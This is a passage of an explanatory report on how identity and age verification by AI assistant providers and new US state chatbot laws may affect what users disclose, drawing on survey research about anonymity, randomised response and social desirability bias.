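# Identity verification and what people tell AI assistants: effects on disclosure, user welfare and misuse monitoring

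## What AI services know about their users, and what they now ask

Identity verification establishes that a user is a particular legal person, usually by checking a government document and comparing its photograph with a live picture of the user's face. Banks have long required it. Since 2025, the companies behind AI assistants (conversational programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude) have begun to ask some users for it, and a few US states have passed laws that require these companies to find out whether a user is a child. People tell assistants about suicidal thoughts, drug use, abuse, debts, crimes and, occasionally, plans to hurt someone. An identification requirement, a rule that users must prove who they are before using all or part of a service, may change what they are willing to say. It may also increase accountability, the expectation that people can be found and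 held responsible for what they say and do. How much candor a society gives up for accountability is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on what the services already know about their users.

### What a service can know

Suppose a nurse takes opioids again after eleven months off them. She wants to ask an AI assistant whether her old dose is now dangerous (it is, because tolerance falls quickly once a person stops) and whether she has to tell her employer. Her questions are a sensitive disclosure because she could face shame or lose her job or licence if anyone linked them to her. How easily someone could do that depends on how she accessed the service.

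| How she uses the service | What the service holds | What it takes to reach her name |
|---|---|---|
| No account | Network address, device details, the conversation itself | A legal demand to her internet provider, or a clue in what she typed |
| Account with an email address | The same, plus her earlier conversations | A legal demand to the email company, or the address itself if it contains her name |
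| Phone number or payment card added | The same, plus a number or billing record | Often a glance at the billing record; otherwise a demand to the phone company or bank |
| Age guessed from behaviour | The same, plus an estimate of her age | No less effort than before |
| Document and selfie | Her legal name, date of birth and photograph, held by the service or its contractor | Looking it up |

Even users in the top row of the table leave data that could help identify them. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, lists device identifiers, location derived from the network address, browsing activity and usage information among the data that Anthropic collects automatically. What users say in conversation can also identify them. A woman who mentions her ward, her town and the clinic that treated her narrows the possibilities to a handful of people, whatever she typed into the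 sign-up form.

Discussions of this subject often confuse anonymity, pseudonymity and confidentiality. A user is anonymous if nobody, including the service, can link what she said to her. A paper questionnaire with no name on it, dropped into a box with hundreds of others, comes close to this. A user is pseudonymous if the service can link what she said to a lasting account but has no proven legal name for that account. Confidentiality is a promise not to pass on what someone says, made by a listener who knows or could learn who she is, such as a doctor. An assistant with an email log-in offers pseudonymity and limited confidentiality. The confidentiality is limited because providers review some conversations for signs of harm and occasionally pass a user's details to the police or emergency services.

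Most chatbot use is therefore pseudonymous already, and anyone with the legal power and the patience could trace much of it. An identification requirement would mean that a user's name is verified in advance instead of having to be traced. The effort of tracing protects users, since nobody is likely to serve a legal demand on a phone company over one nurse's relapse. A name on file takes almost no effort to look up, and the nurse would know that before she typed anything. Still, this is a smaller change than going from an unsigned questionnaire to a signed one, so evidence about unsigned questionnaires should be discounted when applied to chatbots. The discount should be smaller for users who wrongly believe they are anonymous now, because a request for a passport would feel to them like a complete loss of anonymity.

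### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's present system grew out of a lawsuit filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On 16 September OpenAI announced that it was building a system to predict users' ages and might ask for ID in some cases or countries, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). Such a system is one form of age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age or age group, from estimates based on behaviour to inspection of a document.

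OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes how the system worked as of November 2026. The system considers the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and when they use the account, and how long the account has existed. Its estimate can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. The estimate can also change, so an adult's account may later be moved to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards on sensitive content. The account keeps working, but to return to the adult version the user must verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both, and deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID.

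An adult who passes this check has proved her age to OpenAI but not her name. A date of birth is still a better clue to a name than "over 18" alone, especially when combined with a location. The age prediction that precedes the check is a bigger problem for disclosure, because it draws on topics of conversation and so gives a cautious user some reason to wonder what else her questions reveal. OpenAI doesn't run age prediction on verified accounts, so she can stop it by verifying her age where that is available. She can also object by email.

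In a short help page, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI says it occasionally needs more information to make sure that users are eligible for its services. It says this may include a copy of a government ID and that it can make no exceptions. The only reason it gives for requiring identification is "compliance and security measures".

Anthropic keeps the two kinds of check more separate by using a different contractor for each. Claude is for adults only. When signals suggest that a user is under 18, Anthropic disables the account. The user can get it back through a company called Yoti by taking a selfie for software to estimate their age, photographing an ID, or sharing an "over 18" attribute from Yoti's own app. Yoti deletes the material as soon as it has checked the age. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*. This is an attribute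 proof, evidence of one fact that does not reveal who the person is. An adult wrongly judged to be under 18 faces more disruption than on ChatGPT, because she loses the service until she passes, but she gives the provider less information. Some users are blocked before they reach this check. In certain US states, app stores must now verify ages and share the result with developers, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* tells users of the mobile app that the company blocks anyone the store has marked as under 18.

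Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, government-issued photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie; photocopies, student cards and mobile driver's licences are not accepted. Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems, but it sets the rules for their use and can open the verification records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. It promises not to train models on the data and not to share it with anyone else except in response to valid legal process. This is a fairly careful form of confidentiality, in the sense used above, but it is no longer pseudonymity. Once the nurse has passed the check, her legal name is linked to her account, and Anthropic's staff can follow that link without asking a court.

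Anthropic describes only loosely who must verify their identity. It says it is introducing the check for "a few use cases", and that users may see it when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or under other safety and compliance measures. In June 2026 the company added the practice to its privacy policy, effective 8 July. The new text covers scans of documents, selfies and facial geometry templates, which are numerical maps of a face. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that these templates may count as biometric information under state privacy laws. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman then said that the change applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a chance to appeal where they might otherwise have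 faced suspension, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

That statement deserves some weight, but less than a rule would. Anthropic did not disclose how many users are in the subset, according to *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The report also lists the grounds on which Anthropic reserves the right to ask for ID, which go well beyond appeals: confirming who creates and manages an account, enforcing the terms of service, investigating fraud and illegal activity, and dealing with security risks. The company could therefore ask more users for ID at any time without changing the policy. It is not publicly known to have done so as of early December 2026, and the nurse would very probably never be asked. But she has little way of knowing whether a question about illegal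 opioids is the kind that gets flagged.

### What the new laws require

The two important state chatbot laws of 2026 concern age, and neither requires anyone to prove their name, though news reports tend to describe that year's state laws as requiring chatbots to "verify users".

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Its central requirement, in section 21811, is that an operator of a companion chatbot either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions and meet a user's social needs, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants too, as the lawyers Eichen and Leong observed in *Adam's Law* (2026).

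Operators of chatbots in phone apps will mostly determine age without asking for a document. Another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act, has the operating system collect a user's age when they set up the device account and pass developers a signal with one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The operator requests the signal and attaches it to the account. Web browsers are harder because they may provide no signal. The operator must then meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law and have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong report that the state attorney general's proposed regulations would accept facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic methods that confirm that a user is an adult and reveal nothing else, but would reject a user's own statement of their age. Facial analysis will usually be enough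 for a woman of thirty-four, but software can easily take a nineteen-year-old for seventeen, so a nineteen-year-old may well need to show a driver's licence in practice.

An operator could avoid checking ages by treating every user as a child, but this option is unattractive because of the restrictions it brings. Default settings would switch off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. The operator could change these settings only for a user it actually knew to be an adult. These protections take effect on 1 July 2027, but the duty to choose between checking ages and protecting everyone applies earlier, from 1 January.

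Identifying a user as a child also changes what an operator must do after a disclosure. If an operator that admits children concludes that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either alert the parent whose account is connected to the child's, unless the alert would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. If it has notified a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

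Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The text that the legislature passed, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits an operator from offering "unsafe AI companion features" to a user in the state unless the user is not a known minor and the operator has used a permitted method to establish that. These features include output that facilitates suicide or unlawful drug use, but also flattery, personal opinions, and any use of information about the user's health that the system acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. An operator may therefore let an assistant use on Tuesday what the nurse told it about her health on Saturday only after establishing that she is an adult.

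The law covers nearly any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language, with exceptions for narrow tools such as customer service bots, so operators may be strongly tempted to check every user's age. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads the statute as shifting the burden towards affirmative age assurance, even though the text refers to "actual knowledge". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. That uncertainty gives operators another strong reason to find out which users are over 18.

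The New York text does, though, protect users in how their age is checked. Until the attorney general's regulations are in place, an operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either not require government ID or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. Self-declaration counts only when a user declares that they are a minor. The operator may use the information only to determine age and must delete it immediately afterwards, unless another law requires otherwise. Persona's seven-day retention of ChatGPT users' documents seems hard to reconcile with "immediately", so some current arrangements may have to change in January.

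Colorado's 2026 law is broader than either state's. Eichen and Leong read it as requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

Congress could still override much of this. The House passed a package of child safety bills on 29 June 2026, but its future was unclear because it differed from Senate versions, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots among other things, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In September Senate negotiators produced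 a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. When Hochul signed the New York bill at the end of October, LaCasse still described the states as acting in place of the federal government.

Legislators are asking for users' ages, and they allow methods that don't reveal names. Companies are asking for proof of users' names, to deal with abuse, fraud and eligibility. An objection to one of these demands is often weak against the other. The evidence on what people disclose when they are identified by name applies mainly to the companies' checks, and to age checks that end with a document because other methods failed.

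### The safety value of a conversation

Supporters and critics of identification both appeal to safety, but they tend to mean different things by it. A conversation with an assistant can make someone safer by helping the user. The nurse learns that her old dose could kill her, that she should not use alone, and where she might get treatment without losing her licence. A conversation can also make someone safer by alerting the provider that a person is in danger, through misuse monitoring (the provider's automated and human review of conversations for users who plan or commit harm). The safety value of a conversation includes both the help and the warning.

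Messages vary widely in how much they let an assistant help the user and how much they warn of harm. The nurse's question allows a great deal of help and carries almost no warning for anyone but herself. If a man has complained about his wife for a week and now asks which poisons a coroner would miss, the best help the assistant can give him may be a refusal, but the warning matters a great deal. A teenager who describes a plan for suicide gives the assistant both a warning and a chance to help.

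A proven name makes a warning easier to act on, because the provider can tell the police whom to look for without first tracing an account. The warning itself comes from what the person says, and the name doesn't improve the help. If the man types his question despite being asked for a passport, identification has made his wife safer. If the request sends him elsewhere, the provider loses the warning. If it makes the nurse close the window, she loses the help and nobody is better protected.

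## Theory: why being identifiable should change what people say

Whether the nurse types her question depends on what she expects to happen if she does. Survey researchers have studied this kind of decision for decades because they need honest answers from strangers about drug use, abortion and tax fraud. The main obstacle is social desirability bias, the tendency to try to look good by hiding what others disapprove of and overstating what they approve of. In a review, *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, Krumpal (2011) reports that people underreport drinking, smoking, abortions and welfare income, and overreport voting, recycling and wearing seat belts. Krumpal writes an answer as the sum of the truth, a bias and a random error (A = T + b + e). Random errors cancel out over many answers, but the bias remains because people with something to hide tend to err in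 the same direction.

Psychologists divide the bias into impression management and self-deception. In impression management, the speaker knows the truth but deliberately reports something better to win approval or avoid blame. In self-deception, the speaker believes the flattering version. A man who knows he drinks a bottle of wine a night but tells his doctor he has "a couple of glasses" is managing an impression. If he believes it is a couple of glasses, he would give the same answer anonymously, so verifying his identity would not change what he says.

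An identification requirement should therefore act mainly on impression management. *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (Paulhus, 1984) compared scores under anonymous and public conditions, and the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public. Concealing a fault also seems more deliberate than boasting. Andersen and Mayerl, in *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys* (edited by Jann, Krumpal and Wolter, 2019), timed trainee teachers in Germany as they rated their own suitability for the job. Flattering answers came faster when the trait was desirable and slower when it was undesirable. Most sensitive disclosures to an assistant concern something undesirable, so users probably weigh them at least briefly.

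### What makes a question sensitive

*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) distinguishes three reasons a question may be sensitive. It may be intrusive, meaning too private to ask whatever the answer is. The person answering may fear that a third party, such as an employer or the police, will learn the answer. Or the honest answer may conflict with a social norm, which makes the question awkward only for people who have broken it.

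Income is the usual example of an intrusive topic. In three rounds of Germany's general social survey, between 21% and 26% of people gave no figure for household income, while almost everyone gave their age. Intrusiveness matters less with an assistant, because users usually raise the subject themselves. But a request for identification is itself intrusive. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Yan, 2016) lists social security numbers among the things it is sensitive to ask anyone for. Some people with nothing to hide will refuse to photograph their passport, and we can learn little about candor from their refusal.

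Fear of third parties and conflict with a norm often occur together, but they are different. Krumpal describes an online survey in which 2,075 Germans rated several kinds of misconduct. The researchers combined how many people thought each one wrong and how many thought it uncomfortable to admit into one score. Shoplifting scored 79% and cheating on a partner 73%, although only shoplifting is a crime. An unfaithful husband who tells a stranger about his affair has little to worry about beyond the stranger's opinion of him unless his wife finds out, while a shoplifter also has to worry about the police.

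### Disclosure as a choice

Krumpal also describes research by Rasinski and colleagues, who treated an honest answer as a risky decision. In 1994 they gave 192 men and women written scenes of imaginary survey interviews about drunk driving, abortion or past sexual partners, and asked how likely the person in the scene was to tell the truth. They then multiplied the perceived chance of each bad outcome, such as a spouse finding out, by how bad it would be. The products were related to the ratings of honesty. Judgments about imaginary people are weak evidence of what real people do, but the same arithmetic works for an assistant. A person speaks if

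B > E + p × C

where B is the benefit she expects from speaking, E is her embarrassment before the listener, p is the probability, as she sees it, that someone will link the words to her, and C is what that would cost her.

Suppose the nurse would pay $500 for a good answer about her old dose, and that losing her licence would cost her $100,000. The figures in this table are invented.

| Listener | E | p | p × C | Total cost | Does she ask? |
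|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in another town | $600 | 0.1% | $100 | $700 | No |
| Assistant, email account | $20 | 0.1% | $100 | $120 | Yes |
| Assistant, ID checked | $20 | 1% | $1,000 | $1,020 | No |

People feel almost none of the embarrassment with an assistant that they would feel with a doctor. Participants interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often said that they told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgment. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, describe a similar "illusion of privacy" in computerised questionnaires, where answers seem to disappear once entered. The confessional box had a similar purpose. Archbishop Borromeo invented it in 1565, Krumpal notes, to put some distance between priest and sinner.

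An ID check raises p but leaves the embarrassment roughly unchanged. In the example, p rises only from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, but even a small chance of losing a career has a large expected cost. Rearranging the inequality gives the highest probability a user will tolerate, (B − E) / C, which for the nurse is 0.48%, or about one in 200. A man with haemorrhoids who values advice at $100, feels $5 worth of embarrassment and would pay $200 to keep the matter from his colleagues can tolerate a probability of 47.5%, which is higher than any plausible ID check would produce.

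Disclosure should therefore fall most on topics where exposure can bring punishment or the loss of something hard to replace: crimes, plans to hurt someone, custody, immigration status and jobs that need a licence. A mother in a custody dispute who wants to cut down her drinking has a lot to lose, and so does a man with an expired visa who wants to know whether a hospital will report him. Disclosure should fall little on topics that are merely embarrassing. The effect on disclosure of suicidal thoughts is harder to predict. A user who fears that the police will come to the door, or that a hospital will hold him against his will, has a strong reason to stay silent, but his need to talk may be strong enough that he does so anyway.

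An ID check silences only people who would accept the old probability of being identified but not the new one. A careful poisoner already reveals nothing about his plan to a service that holds his email address, so an ID requirement doesn't change what he says. The warnings that monitoring could lose come from people who are angry, careless or undecided.

### Belief about traceability, and where the words are lost

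The p in the inequality is the user's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an experiment in which people's answers depended on whether they believed a human was watching, not on whether one was. A new clause in a privacy policy should have no effect on the many users who never read it. A check that sends the provider only "over 18" could reduce candor as much as full identification, if the user has just held her driving licence up to a camera and doubts that this is all the provider receives.

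Promises of confidentiality may help a little. Krumpal reports a review by Singer and colleagues which found that they improved answers to sensitive questions, though only slightly on average. But in three other experiments by Singer and colleagues, on non-sensitive topics, long and elaborate promises led more people to refuse than short promises or none. A page of detail about retention periods and encryption may mainly make the nurse think there is something to worry about.

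Some users also underestimate the risk they run today. *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that conversations with a chatbot aren't protected by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and that a court can demand them. If an ID check makes such a user more cautious, part of her silence is a reasonable response to a risk that was already there. News of an arrest based on chatbot records might also make her more cautious. People may give little weight to the probability of harm until the harm is vivid, a hypothesis that *Experimental studies of disclosure risk, disclosure harm, topic sensitivity, and survey participation* set out to test.

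Yan describes three points at which surveys lose information, and each has a counterpart with AI assistants. Some people decline to take part, especially those with something to hide. The nurse might never open the assistant, or might leave when it asks for her passport. Others take part but skip the question. She might use her account only for recipes and work emails and never mention opioids. And some answer but edit what they say. She might ask on behalf of "a friend" and leave out the sleeping pills she also takes.

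Editing may be the most dangerous of the three for the user, because she still gets an answer and has reason to trust it. Sedatives greatly increase the risk of an opioid overdose, so advice that ignores them could be worse than none. Editing is also the hardest for a provider to detect, because usage statistics show a fall in the number of users but not a detail that someone left out.

### Reasons to expect little silence, or better answers

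Identification could also make people answer more carefully, since people who can't be traced have less reason to take care over what they say. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, Krosnick (1991) described how some survey respondents "satisfice": when a good answer would take real work, they search their memory carelessly or not at all and give an answer that is just good enough. Anonymity could make this worse. According to the British Psychological Society, Lelkes and colleagues, including Krosnick, warned that promising anonymity to students who fill in questionnaires for course credit may license half-hearted answers.

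Research on accountability offers some support. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, told some of their 325 participants that they would have to justify their political opinions to another person, and had them sign their names. Of these participants, those who did not know the other person's views thought in more complex and self-critical ways. Those who knew the views shifted towards them, and those who had already committed to a position put their effort into defending it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider literature on when accountability reduces bias and when it amplifies it. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call accountability "no panacea", and Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability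 do not improve judgment.

An ID check meets few of the conditions under which accountability helps. The nurse can already guess what her audience, her employer or a licensing board, thinks of opioid use. Her relapse has already happened, so accountability is more likely to prompt excuses than reflection. She also has a better reason than any survey respondent to describe her situation carefully, because the quality of the advice depends on it. Satisficing theory therefore fits her poorly, since it describes people who gain little from being accurate.

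The argument for accountability is stronger when disclosures are false. Some people type threats to see what the assistant will do, or invent a crisis. Krumpal cites surveys in which teenagers reported more drug use when they answered at school, among their friends, than when they answered at home. One interpretation is that some of them exaggerated at school. If identification discourages jokes and boasts, the provider's reviewers will have fewer false alarms to check, and the total fall in disclosures will be larger than the fall in true ones. Even some true disclosures may be unwise. *Disclose with Care* (2026) treats oversharing with chatbots as a problem and tests tools that let people remove personal details afterwards.

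A different objection is that people will complain about the check and then forget it. Researchers call the gap between the privacy people say they want and what they do the privacy paradox. Chatbot users provide many examples. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites analyses of large public collections of conversations, which contain health conditions, locations, email addresses and passport numbers. A user might show her ID once to get help with a spreadsheet. When she has something painful to say months later, she may no longer be thinking about the check, and the assistant's replies are as patient as before. On this view, the p in the inequality rises sharply at the check and then falls back.

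This argument is serious, but the privacy paradox is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Someone who cares about privacy and still confides in a chatbot may simply think that the benefit is large and exposure unlikely. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) notes the legal scholar Daniel Solove's caution that the term "privacy paradox" oversimplifies behaviour that depends heavily on context. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cites research in which users of conversational agents shared sensitive facts about their health and habits but withheld direct identifiers. If those users talk freely because they have withheld their names, their openness is a poor guide to what they would do once the company had their names.

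Finally, people may trust a verified service more. Patients give a doctor their names and then tell her things they have told nobody else. Verification may suggest that the service is serious and keeps out impostors, and a trusted promise of confidentiality lowers p even when the listener knows who is speaking. Trust in a company already affects where people confide. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude almost exclusively for mental health and wellness, partly because they thought Anthropic protected privacy better. But a doctor's promise is backed by professional duties and the law, while an AI company's promise rests mostly on its own policy, which it can change.

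### Measuring the loss

The share of disclosures lost, d, puts these theories on a common scale:

d = 1 − (rate of disclosure when identified ÷ rate when not identified)

If 40 of every 1,000 users mention illegal drug use when there is no ID check and 30 do when there is one, d is 25%. If a study finds 1.5 times as much disclosure without names as with them, d is one third. A negative d means that identification increased disclosure.

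The rate must include the people who leave. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 users refuse the check and 30 of the remaining 800 mention drugs. The rate among those who stayed is 3.75%, compared with 4% before, so d is only 6% and the requirement looks almost harmless. But d is still 25% when the rate is calculated over the original 1,000. Some of those who left may have asked another assistant instead, in which case the first provider lost their disclosures but they may still have got help.

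| Theory | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Cost of exposure | d is large for crimes, custody and licensed work, near zero for what is merely embarrassing, and changes with users' beliefs about traceability |
| Accountability | Named answers are more accurate, and the missing disclosures turn out to be mostly careless or false |
| Privacy paradox | People predict a large d when asked, but the measured d is small or fades within weeks of the check |
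| Trust in a verified service | d is negative, at least among users who believe the promise of confidentiality |

Either the risks of exposure or accountability could explain a fall in disclosures, so counting disclosures alone cannot separate their effects. Most survey experiments deal with this problem by assuming that more admissions of bad behaviour mean more honesty. Checking answers against medical or administrative records would be better, and Krumpal considers such studies the gold standard, but data protection rules often prevent them and many behaviours leave no records.

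## Survey experiments: computers, names and honest answers

Theory predicts that people with a lot to lose will stay silent if they have to prove who they are, but not how many such people there are. Survey researchers have come closest to counting them, because they can put the same questions to similar groups under different conditions and compare how many people admit to something. They have varied both the survey mode, which is how people answer (for instance aloud to an interviewer, on paper or on a computer), and identification, which is whether anyone can connect the answers to a particular person. The two are easy to confuse, but a computer survey may ask for a name on its first screen, and an interview in the street can be anonymous even though people answer face to face.

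An ID check identifies the nurse but doesn't change the mode, since she types into the same box before and after it. A change of mode mostly affects her embarrassment, E, while giving her name affects p, her chance of being traced. Studies of computers and paper can therefore help explain why she confides in an assistant at all, but we need studies of names to predict what she would stop saying after an ID check.

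### Computers, paper and interviewers

The largest body of evidence on survey mode is a meta-analysis by Gnambs and Kaspar. It covers experiments in which people filled in the same questions about drug use, sex, crime and being a victim of abuse themselves, either on paper or on a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar collected 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with about 125,000 people in total. One American sample supplied 80,515 of them, so they capped the weight of the largest studies. On average, 1.19 times as many people admitted to a behaviour on a computer as on paper.

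The paper labels this figure an odds ratio, which would normally need converting before it could be read as a share of disclosures. Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no, so a rise from 20% to 23% is a ratio of 1.15 in proportions but about 1.19 in odds. The paper's formula divides one proportion by the other, so 1.19 can be used directly to calculate d. Moving people from a computer to paper would lose 1 − 1/1.19, or 16%, of their admissions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 22%.

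| Topic | Ratio, computer to paper | Share lost on paper | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | 1.29 | 22% | Yes |
| Alcohol, tobacco and drugs | 1.17 | 15% | Yes |
| Crime and delinquency | 1.14 | 12% | No |
| Abuse suffered, suicide attempts | 1.07 | 7% | No |

The computer increased reporting more for more sensitive behaviours. Gnambs and Kaspar ranked behaviours by how often American teenagers skipped the question in a national survey, relative to how many said yes. Heroin use ranked near the top and fighting at the bottom. In their model, the ratio was 1.63 for highly sensitive behaviours and 1.43 for milder ones. It was 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for those who answered in a group, such as a school class. Most of these figures exceed the overall 1.19, largely because the model projects them to 2008 along a curve fitted to results that fell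 during the 1990s and then rose again. The differences between the figures are more trustworthy than the figures themselves. Sexual abuse was an exception, because teenagers often skipped the question but the computer made little difference to how many reported it.

Removing an interviewer seems to matter somewhat more than replacing paper with a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an estimate by Tourangeau and Yan, based on seven studies, that people reported illegal drug use 1.3 times as often when they filled in the answers themselves as when an interviewer asked the questions. By that estimate, an interviewer would reduce admissions by about 23%. Teenagers also report less drinking and marijuana use when their parents are in the room.

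Two other meta-analyses seem to contradict the finding on computers, but their measures limit the comparison. In 1999, Richman and colleagues found only small and generally insignificant differences between computers and paper on measures of personality traits. A 2014 meta-analysis of 51 studies with 16,700 participants found an average difference of almost exactly zero on social desirability scales. These scales ask people whether they are, for example, always courteous or always good listeners, and anyone who claims every such virtue is probably flattering themselves. Admitting to being a poor listener carries almost no risk, even on paper with an interviewer watching, so using a computer can do little to reduce fear. The scales also partly measure self-deception, which a change of machine would not affect.

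The same two researchers, Gnambs and Kaspar, obtained both results, which supports this explanation. In 2017, three years after reporting the 1.19 for behaviours, they found no advantage for web surveys on social desirability. The size of the effect on behaviours is still somewhat uncertain, because their 2014 work found that newer studies tended to be larger, which suggests that some of the big early effects were flukes. However, they tested for publication bias in their own data and found none.

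Their meta-analysis doesn't directly measure the effect of names. They excluded every study that made respondents identifiable, because earlier research had suggested that computers make people more candid only when the answers are anonymous. If that is right, it matters more for AI assistants than the 16% does. People's openness with a computer would depend on believing they are anonymous, and an ID check could remove the benefit of using a computer as well as the benefit of anonymity. Experiments with virtual interviewers bear on the same possibility.

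### What happens when people give their names

In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent information about cheating for 79 of them. Some students answered anonymously. The researchers could identify the others but promised them confidentiality. Among students who had cheated, 74% of those who answered anonymously admitted it, compared with 25% of those who could be identified. So d, the share of true admissions lost when students could be identified, was 1 − 25/74, or 66%.

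The sample was small. If all 79 students had cheated and half were in each group, the 95% interval for d would run from about 40% to 80%, and wider if fewer had cheated. But even 40% would be a large loss, well above anything in the studies of mode.

Ong and Weiss also led some students to believe that cheating was common and others that it was rare, but this made no difference. If shame had kept the identified students quiet, hearing that many others cheated should have made them at least a little more willing to admit it. Fear of punishment fits the result better. A student who admits to cheating in a questionnaire at her own university gives evidence to the institution that can discipline her, and she may doubt that staff would keep a promise of confidentiality when talking to each other. Few chatbot users are in quite that position; the nurse's employer, for example, does not run the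 assistant. So 66% is probably closer to an upper limit for ID checks than to a typical value, particularly because chatbot users start out pseudonymous rather than anonymous, as these students were.

Other experiments also found that people disclose less when they can be identified, but they don't provide an estimate of d. *Assessing base rates of sexual behavior using the unmatched count technique* describes research by Hormes, Gerhardstein and Griffin in which people with HIV reported significantly more substance abuse in anonymous surveys than in confidential ones. In an experiment with 358 undergraduates, those who could be identified were more likely to quit the questionnaire before finishing. Women in that group also chose "prefer not to respond" to sensitive questions more often than men did. Some of the lost disclosures were therefore open refusals, which researchers can at least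 count.

In Alexander and Fisher's experiment, some participants believed that a machine could detect their lies, some answered anonymously, and some answered where the experimenter might see what they wrote. Men and women reported very similar sexual behaviour under the fake lie detector. Their answers differed moderately when anonymous and most when the experimenter might look. The pattern was clearest for masturbation and pornography, which people consider less acceptable in women. Anonymity evidently removed only part of the distortion, so d measures how much less people disclose when identified than when anonymous, and their anonymous answers are already incomplete. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite a finding that between 30% and 70% of drug users whose use had been clinically confirmed underreport it in surveys.

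Being traceable doesn't always put people off taking part. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias* pooled seven experiments on postal health surveys, some of which had a number on the questionnaire or envelope so that researchers could tell who had replied. Participation differed by only 2.4 percentage points between the identifiable and non-identifiable versions. However, a small printed number is much less intrusive than a request for a passport, and many recipients may not have thought about what it was for.

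### Making an answer untraceable when the person is known

Survey researchers have another way to study traceability, which is to let the interviewer know exactly who is speaking but not what her answer means. The technique is called randomised response. In a version of the original method, which Warner devised in 1965, the nurse would draw a card in secret from a pack of ten. Seven cards read "I have used heroin" and three read "I have never used heroin". She says only whether the statement on her card is true. Nobody can tell which statement she means, but the researcher can still work out the total:

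π = (λ + q − 1) ÷ (2q − 1)

Here π is the share of people who have used heroin, λ is the share who say "true", and q is the chance of drawing the first statement. If 42% say "true" and q is 0.7, then π is 0.12 ÷ 0.4, or 30%.

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) includes six studies in which the researchers already knew that each person had done what they were asked about. On average, 38% of answers were false under randomised response, compared with 49% under ordinary questioning. Truthful answers were therefore about 18% less common (51% rather than 62%) under ordinary questioning, where an answer could be held against the person who gave it.

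That figure matters because it comes from checked answers by people whose identity was known throughout, but it averages very uneven results. In a study by Kulka and colleagues, randomised response did worse than a face-to-face interview, with 28% false answers against 16%. The method is complicated, and some people misunderstand it or don't trust it. In a study by van der Heijden and colleagues, it did much better, with 51% to 54% false answers against 75% face to face. Direct questions on a computer did worst in that study, with 81% false answers, so using a computer did not make people candid about something they badly wanted to hide.

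Extra protection may have no effect when people already feel safe. Weber asked about sexual motivation using a related technique, in which respondents report only the sum of a sensitive number and a harmless one. The answers did not differ significantly from those in an ordinary online survey. People apparently considered the ordinary survey anonymous enough for a topic that is merely private. This fits the prediction that p matters little when C is small.

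### When a trial of privacy gives no clear answer

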